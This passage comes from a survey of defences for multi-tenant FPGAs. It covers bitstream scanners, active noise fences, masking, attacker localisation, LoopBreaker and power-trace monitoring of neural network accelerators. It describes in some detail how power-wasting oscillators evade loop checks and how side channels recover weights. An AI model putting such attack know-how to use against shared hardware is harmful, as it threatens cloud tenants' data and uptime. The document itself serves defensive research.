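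The test designs are also a problem. Both datasets come from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden inside otherwise useful designs. Trojans differ from sensors and power-wasting circuits, and neither study reports results for ring oscillators or TDCs. The larger dataset averages 60 versions of each original design, made by changing the software's placement and wiring options. If versions of the same design appeared in both the training and test sets, the detector may have done well partly by recognising designs it had already seen, and its accuracy on a customer's unfamiliar design could be much lower.

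BLADEI's neural network also examines only 4,096 bytes of each file, about 0.1% of the average 3.86-megabyte bitstream. The byte counts cover the whole file, but a small malicious circuit hardly changes them. A six-input look-up table stores 64 bits, so the contents of 100 tables take up 800 bytes, or 0.02% of an average file, not counting their wiring.

### Screening in hardware

BLADEI takes 16.4 seconds per file and spends about 15 of them counting bytes and computing the other statistics. Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose doing this with a circuit on the FPGA that reads the bitstream as it passes from memory to the configuration controller. At one byte per cycle and 100 MHz, the circuit would process 3.86 megabytes in 38.6 milliseconds. A more detailed estimate, which includes setting up and reading out the counters, is 46 milliseconds.

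These figures are projections, because the researchers have not yet built the complete system. The classifier would still need about 1.4 seconds, so the total would fall from 16.4 seconds to about 1.45, an 11-fold improvement. The paper's figure of roughly 320-fold applies only to computing the statistics.

Amazon would gain little from fast screening, since its customers already wait much longer for an image. It would be more useful in a system that often swaps circuits on a shared chip, where a new tenant's circuit may have to start within a fraction of a second. But such a system could scan each bitstream once, when the tenant submits it, and store the result. Screening at loading time is necessary mainly if someone could have changed the file after that scan.

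### Secrecy against inspection

A provider has to see a design to inspect it, but some customers regard their circuits as trade secrets. A company that has built an unusually efficient neural network accelerator, for example, may not want a cloud provider to see how it works. AWS accepts encrypted checkpoints, but customers still have to trust AWS because, La and colleagues argue, encryption only obscures the design and the provider could reverse-engineer it from the bitstream.

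La and colleagues suggest that scanning bitstreams instead of checkpoints would better protect customers' designs. The gain seems small with FPGADefender, which starts by reconstructing the circuit. A detector that only counts bytes reveals much less to the provider, but this makes it harder to judge whether an alarm is justified. If customers kept their checkpoints and submitted finished bitstreams, the provider would also lose its protection against short circuits and would depend on the scanner to find them.

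### Attackers who adapt

Neither of the trained detectors was tested against an attacker trying to evade it. Both papers leave this to future work, and Stahle-Smith and colleagues mention that an attacker might change a file's statistics without changing what the circuit does. Results against a fixed collection of old Trojans are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who can test a design on it before submitting. BLADEI, FPGADefender and the manufacturer's design rules are all public.

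Attackers quickly found ways around the fixed check for combinational loops. The oscillators in *DeepStrike* passed it and still caused faults. In *Deep-Dup*, strikes with such oscillators succeeded less often than those with ordinary ones, so the rule made the attack harder but did not prevent it. Later sensors avoided both loops and carry chains, so a scanner that looked for the usual form of a TDC would not detect them.

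The adders and multipliers that Gnad, Meyers and colleagues turned into sensors in 2021 are harder still to ban, because honest customers use the same circuits. The sensors differ in running too fast for their signals to arrive on time, which the design software can detect. On F1, however, AWS reported timing violations without rejecting the designs. La and colleagues point out that stricter enforcement would also affect legitimate users, citing a neural network accelerator that ran up to 40% faster than its timing limit without a substantial loss of accuracy.

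An attacker can use cipher circuits to waste power without breaking any timing rule. For example, they could load the same AES circuits that another customer uses to encrypt network traffic, then start them all at once to lower a neighbour's voltage. The two customers' bitstreams could be identical, so no scanner could tell them apart before the circuits run.

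## Active fences and monitoring while circuits run

Other defences act only while both tenants' designs are running. *Mitigating Side-Channel attacks in the context of Multi-Tenant FPGA usage* (Diktopoulos, 2022) names hiding and masking as the two main strategies against eavesdropping. Hiding makes the victim's voltage dips harder to pick out, and masking randomises the values that cause them. To counter fault attacks, a provider can monitor the supply voltage and switch off the tenant that is pulling it down.

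### A fence of switching circuits

*Active Fences against Voltage-based Side Channels in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Krautter, Gnad and colleagues, 2019) proposes placing a band of switching circuits, usually ring oscillators, between the two tenants. A random fence keeps changing how many oscillators run, which adds noise to the attacker's readings. A feedback fence uses its own voltage sensor to run more oscillators when the victim draws little current and fewer when the victim draws a lot, so the total load stays roughly constant. The feedback always lags slightly, so a voltage dip that lasts a single clock cycle may be over before the fence responds.

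An active fence's load has to vary or respond to the victim. Oscillators that are always on add no noise, and Moini and colleagues found that a heavy, steady load made the digits they recovered clearer.

A fence takes up little area but can draw a lot of power. Karachalios (2024), in *Mitigating HW-Based Side-Channel Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments*, tested fences on a ZedBoard, including one of 1,024 oscillators. If each oscillator takes one look-up table, that fence fills about 2% of the chip. On a larger Intel Stratix 10, Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier (2021), in *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, measured about 2.5 milliwatts per oscillator. At that rate, 1,024 oscillators would draw 2.6 watts when all are on, while one of the FINN accelerators discussed below draws 0.9 watts.

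Other tenants' circuits can provide noise without this overhead. Karachalios ran additional circuits next to an AES victim and found that ciphers hid the victim better than other circuits did. Adding a fence made the attack considerably harder still. But a provider can't rely on other tenants' circuits being active whenever the victim is running.

Amazon's ban on combinational loops would also stop customers from building an ordinary ring oscillator fence. The provider would have to supply the fence, or customers would have to build one from other switching circuits.

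### Why averaging defeats noise

Suppose the victim's activity changes the attacker's reading by s, and random noise has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging n traces leaves s unchanged but reduces the noise to σ/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = √n · s/σ

If a voltage dip moves a time-to-digital converter (TDC) reading by half a tap and the noise is 2 taps, averaging 100 traces reduces the noise to 0.2 taps and gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5. A fence that raises the noise to 8 taps cuts that ratio to 0.625. To get back to 2.5, the attacker has to average the noise down from 8 taps to 0.2, which takes 40² = 1,600 traces. Quadrupling the noise therefore means the attacker needs 16 times as many traces. A feedback fence that shrinks the signal to a quarter has the same effect.

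Correlation power analysis follows the same rule. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimate the number of traces with the formula

N = 3 + 8·Z² / ln²((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))

where ρ is the correlation for the right guess and Z depends on the confidence the attacker wants. For 99.99% confidence, Z is about 3.72. A correlation of 0.049 then requires about 11,500 traces, and a quarter of that correlation requires about 184,000.

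An attacker can often collect sixteen times as many traces. At 1,000 runs a second, the attack on binary weights would take less than seven minutes instead of 25 seconds, and the AES attack on Amazon's F1 would take a little over two hours instead of about eight minutes. Four busy AES circuits had a smaller effect in Udugama and colleagues' test, raising the number of traces needed sevenfold.

A noisier fence also needs more oscillators. If each one switches at random, independently of the others, the noise grows only with the square root of their number, so four times the noise takes 16 times as many oscillators. Switching them in large groups produces more noise from the same area. But a fence with one group has only two levels, on and off, and an attacker might recognise the jumps and subtract them.

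Noise from an active fence protects a secret much better when the attacker can record only a limited number of traces. A customer can change an AES key before an attacker has recorded enough encryptions to recover it, and may send a private photograph or voice recording to the accelerator only once. A network's weights usually stay the same for much longer, so a fence protects them least.

### Masking the multiplications

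Rajabzadeh and Jahanian tested masking on LeNet, a small digit-recognition network. They first attacked its convolution layer with an on-chip sensor. They set all pixels but one to zero so that the running sum equaled a single product, then tested all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit weight. With 20,000 traces, the correct value had the highest correlation, 0.049, although a weight and its negative gave the same result. A 16-bit weight is a harder target than the three binary weights that Dubey and colleagues recovered, but this attack targeted only one weight and requires the attacker to choose the input.

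Their main defence splits each carry bit c in an adder into two bits, c′ and c″, with the help of a random bit. The two always satisfy

c = c′ ⊕ c″

where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. If c is 0, the pair is 00 or 11 with equal probability, and if c is 1, it is 01 or 10. Either way the pair contains one 1 on average, so the average power no longer depends on c. The spread still does, because the number of ones is 0 or 2 in the first case and always 1 in the second. An attacker who looks at the variation between traces instead of their average could therefore still learn c. This is a second-order attack, which Rajabzadeh and Jahanian leave to future work.

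The masked adder increased the network's look-up table count by 6%, and a masked multiplier increased it by 8%. A third variant, which increased it by 5%, combines both factors of a multiplication with a random number and corrects the product afterwards. It is unclear how the circuit could find the correction without first computing the true product, which would leak information.

None of the attacks on the three protected versions succeeded with 160,000 traces. The paper's claim that the attack became eight times harder comes from dividing this number by the original 20,000, so eight is a minimum. The remaining correlations, between 0.021 and 0.038, seem inconsistent with this result. By the formula above, they should have let the attack succeed with at most about 65,500 traces, so they may belong to wrong guesses.

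The overhead could be much higher on a large accelerator. The masked multiplier added 704 look-up tables. If these protect a single multiplier, a circuit with 100 multipliers would need another 70,400 tables, which is more than the chip on a PYNQ-Z2 has.

### Training a network to leak less

The training method that Meyers describes needs no extra hardware. The defender first records power traces for many combinations of images and weights, and trains a second network to predict the trace from both. The defender needs this simulator because training the victim's network requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the trace, which the defender can't measure on the real chip. The defender then trains the victim's network to classify correctly while keeping the simulated trace as constant as possible.

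The group tested this on a ZCU104 against the attack that reconstructs digits with a trained generator:

| Victim | Recovered digits recognised | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuit | 65.75% | 0.56 |
| Weights streamed in during use | 38.70% | 0.34 |
| Streamed weights and protective training | 22.07% | 0.25 |
| Guessing | 10% | close to 0 |

The reduction of about 66% mentioned earlier compares the first and third rows. Much of it comes from streaming the weights, which adds activity that hides the image. Training alone lowered recognition from 38.70% to 22.07%, a reduction of 43%. The victim's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but some information still leaks. A defender would also have to repeat the training for every new network.

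### Finding the tenant that wastes power

To stop a fault attack, the provider has to know which tenant is responsible. Provelengios and colleagues located the attacker by measuring the voltage drop, which is largest near the power-wasting circuit. They spread 218 ring oscillator sensors over a Stratix 10 and mapped the voltage, which was lowest around the attacker. Location estimates from 10 sensors could miss the attacker's region, but estimates from 50 or more fell inside it.

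The working system only has to identify which of four tenants' regions an attack comes from, so it uses 36 sensors, nine per region. Every 5 microseconds, a processor on the chip compares each region's oscillation count with its normal value. If the count falls to 93% or less, the processor stops that region's clock. The attacking circuit, a clocked design modelled on AES, lowered the voltage at its centre from 900 to 827 millivolts and crashed an unprotected board every time. The system stopped all 1,000 attacks before the board crashed, after an average of 9.95 microseconds.

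The sensors took up less than 0.1% of the chip's logic, and the connection to the processor took up about 2%. But like Amazon's clock cut-off, the system can't stop circuits that oscillate by themselves. The tests also included only one malicious region. An attacker who rented several could spread the load among them so that no single region stood out.

### Cutting the wires

*LoopBreaker* (Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues) stops self-oscillating circuits by disconnecting their wiring. When a TDC detects the voltage drop they cause, a reconfiguration manager sends the chip 310 commands that disable all the interconnect in the attacker's region. The chip carries them out in 1.5 microseconds at 200 MHz, while overwriting the region with an empty design takes 200 microseconds, even with a compressed bitstream.

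The group tested LoopBreaker on a ZCU102 board against an attacker who knew the most destructive switching pattern for the board. Without a defence, oscillators that evade the check for combinational loops crashed the board in every run when they took up 30% or 45% of the chip. Overwriting the attacker's region came too late to prevent these crashes, but LoopBreaker prevented all of them. It also prevented crashes from ordinary ring oscillators, which are stronger, on up to 22.5% of the chip, but at 30% they crashed the board every time. A provider could reject ordinary ring oscillators by checking designs before loading them, so this check and LoopBreaker complement each other.

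LoopBreaker doesn't locate the attacker, so it would need a sensor network like the one on the Stratix 10 to do that. To save time, it keeps the most recently loaded region selected, ready to disconnect. This helps against a tenant who attacks immediately, but not against one who waits until another tenant's design has been loaded.

A voltage drop could also corrupt LoopBreaker's commands, as it corrupted bitstreams in *Hacking the Fabric*. LoopBreaker has to send its commands during such a drop, and it resets the checksum instead of using it to verify them. LoopBreaker succeeded in tests during real attacks, so this problem is not fatal, but no test used an attack aimed at the commands.

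### Too slow to prevent faults

A crash takes several microseconds to develop, whereas a single late clock cycle is enough for a timing fault:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One strike in *DeepStrike* | 0.01 microseconds |
| One strike in *Deep-Dup* | 0.05 microseconds |
| LoopBreaker disconnects a region | 1.5 microseconds |
| The Stratix 10 system stops a clock | 10 microseconds on average |
| Successful crash in the LoopBreaker tests | At least 12 to 26 microseconds |
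| Overwriting a region with an empty design | 200 microseconds |

At 100 MHz, LoopBreaker takes 150 clock cycles to react. In the worst case, the oscillators that evade the loop check caused timing faults in every run, with or without the defence. When the attacker had to guess the switching pattern, LoopBreaker lowered the share of runs with faults from 90% to 42.5% for an attacker with 30% of the chip, but made no difference for one with 45% of the chip. The victims were adders with almost no slack, so a more cautious design would probably suffer fewer faults.

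The slower sensors could miss short strikes. A 10-nanosecond strike takes up only 0.2% of a 5-microsecond reading. Even if it slowed an oscillator by 20%, the total count would fall by only 0.04%, far less than the 7% drop that triggers the Stratix 10 system. A TDC takes a reading in every clock cycle, so it is much more likely to detect the strike.

An alarm is useful even if it comes too late to prevent a fault. Nassar and colleagues report that their sensor detected every attack that caused a fault, so the provider could warn the other tenants. A neural network's owner could then discard the result and process the image again. After an attack like *Deep-Dup*, the accelerator would first have to reload the damaged weights.

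Amazon's cut-off, which AWS also documents for F2, is coarser. Provelengios and colleagues put its limit on F1 at 85 watts, while La and colleagues observed roughly 105. F1 also gave customers only one power measurement a minute. The cut-off protects the server from a circuit that draws too much power overall, but brief strikes add little to the total. If several tenants shared the chip, a cut-off that stopped every clock would also let one tenant shut down the others.

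### Using the power trace to check the network

An accelerator's owner can place a sensor beside it and use the readings to check that the accelerator is working normally. Meyers describes two detectors of this kind for binarized networks built with FINN. Neither needs access to the values inside the network.

One detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph given to a network trained only on digits. A network usually assigns such an image to one of its categories. The detector reduces the trace to a simple score, such as its lowest reading, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The next table shows how many unfamiliar inputs it detected with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The last column gives the best result from five existing methods, most of which use the network's output scores.

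| Network trained on | Unfamiliar input | Power trace | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 69% | 46% |
| Digits | Grey photographs | 87% | 46% |
| Digits | Altered digits | 33% | 14% |
| Digits | Random noise | 100% | 62% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Other small photographs | 50% | 29% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers | 32% | 42% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs | 22% | 52% |
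| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random noise | 100% | 50% |

The power trace also did better on all four kinds of unfamiliar input to a network for traffic signs. Its advantage is clearest for inputs that look nothing like the training data, and it can be used to flag an unfamiliar input before the network has finished. However, the trace also depends on the previous input, because FINN circuits don't reset between images. The method assumes that an unfamiliar image follows a familiar one, so a long series of unfamiliar images might be harder to detect.

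The detector uses 60 look-up tables, and its sensors use another 2,136, or 0.93% of the chip. Together they draw 0.29 watts, which adds 31% to the accelerator's 0.93 watts.

The other detector looks for flipped weights and for neurons stuck at one value. It divides the trace into short windows, adds up the readings in each and compares each sum with a learned threshold. It then combines the results in a vote that gives more weight to the more reliable windows.

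Single votes can be unreliable, so the detector combines several images. Suppose it flags 95% of faulty runs but also 36% of normal ones. If it raises an alarm only when at least 9 of the last 11 runs are flagged, the false alarm rate is

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.36ᵏ · 0.64¹¹⁻ᵏ, with k running from 9 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 11. This gives about 0.3%, while the detector still catches about 98% of lasting faults. Both figures assume that errors in different runs are independent.

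With random flips in 5% of the weights, the detector reached a detection rate above 99% without false alarms after 10 to 17 images, depending on the network. At 30 images a second, this takes less than 0.6 seconds. With 1% of the weights flipped, it needed 30 to 43 images for the two digit networks. It couldn't detect this level in an acceptable time in the larger traffic-sign network, but the flips lowered that network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Stuck neurons took 3 to 5 images to detect in a convolutional digit network and 13 to 55 in a fully connected one. The detector again needed only about 60 look-up tables. Four sensors took up 3.9% of the smaller test chip, but Meyers considers one enough.

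These results concern random faults, such as those from ageing, and provide little evidence about a deliberate attack on selected weights. *Deep-Dup*'s attack on ResNet-50 hit only about 0.0001% of the weight packages, so the change in the network's own power use would probably be far too small to notice. A sensor would be more likely to detect the voltage drops that cause the damage.

Power traces can also help an owner recognise a stolen network. Meyers generated 128 inputs per network that should cause especially high or low power use. Power use matched the prediction for at least 91% of the inputs when they were run on the network they were generated for, and for at most 70% on other networks. In 200 comparisons across two boards and several temperatures, a threshold of 90% identified every network correctly. But the owner would need a sensor on the suspected thief's chip, which a cloud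 provider is unlikely to allow.

### Who has to act

| Defence | Who acts | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer per FPGA | Provider | Unused space on the chip | In use at Amazon |
| Ban on combinational loops | Provider | Some honest designs rejected | In use at Amazon |
| Clock cut-off at high total power | Provider | Stops the whole design | In use at Amazon |
| Sensors that locate an attacker | Provider | About 2% of the logic | Research prototype |
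| LoopBreaker | Provider | A sensor and a modified manager | Research prototype |
| Active fence | Provider or victim | Extra power, some area | Research prototype |
| Masking | Victim | 5% to 8% more logic in a small network | Research prototype |
| Training against leakage | Victim | Retraining, less than a point of accuracy | Research prototype |
| Detection from power traces | Victim | Sensors and their power use | Research prototype |
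| Separate supply regions | Chip maker | A new chip design | Proposal |

Victims can adopt masking and protective training on their own, but neither stops another tenant from causing faults, and only the provider can switch that tenant off. Amazon has less need for the prototypes as long as it gives each customer a whole chip, because an attack would then mostly disturb the attacker's own design.

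Gnad, Rapp and colleagues suggest dividing the FPGA's fabric into voltage islands, each with its own power supply. A chip maker could weaken both kinds of attack this way, because if every tenant had an island, one tenant's current would no longer directly lower another's voltage.

Each island would probably need its own regulator, capacitors and supply pins. The manufacturer would have to fix the islands' sizes in advance, although customers may need anywhere from a tenth of the chip to all of it. Some leakage would likely remain because the islands would still draw power from the same board. Researchers have sent signals even between separate boards through a shared power supply unit. Existing FPGAs can't be converted, so a provider would have to buy new ones.
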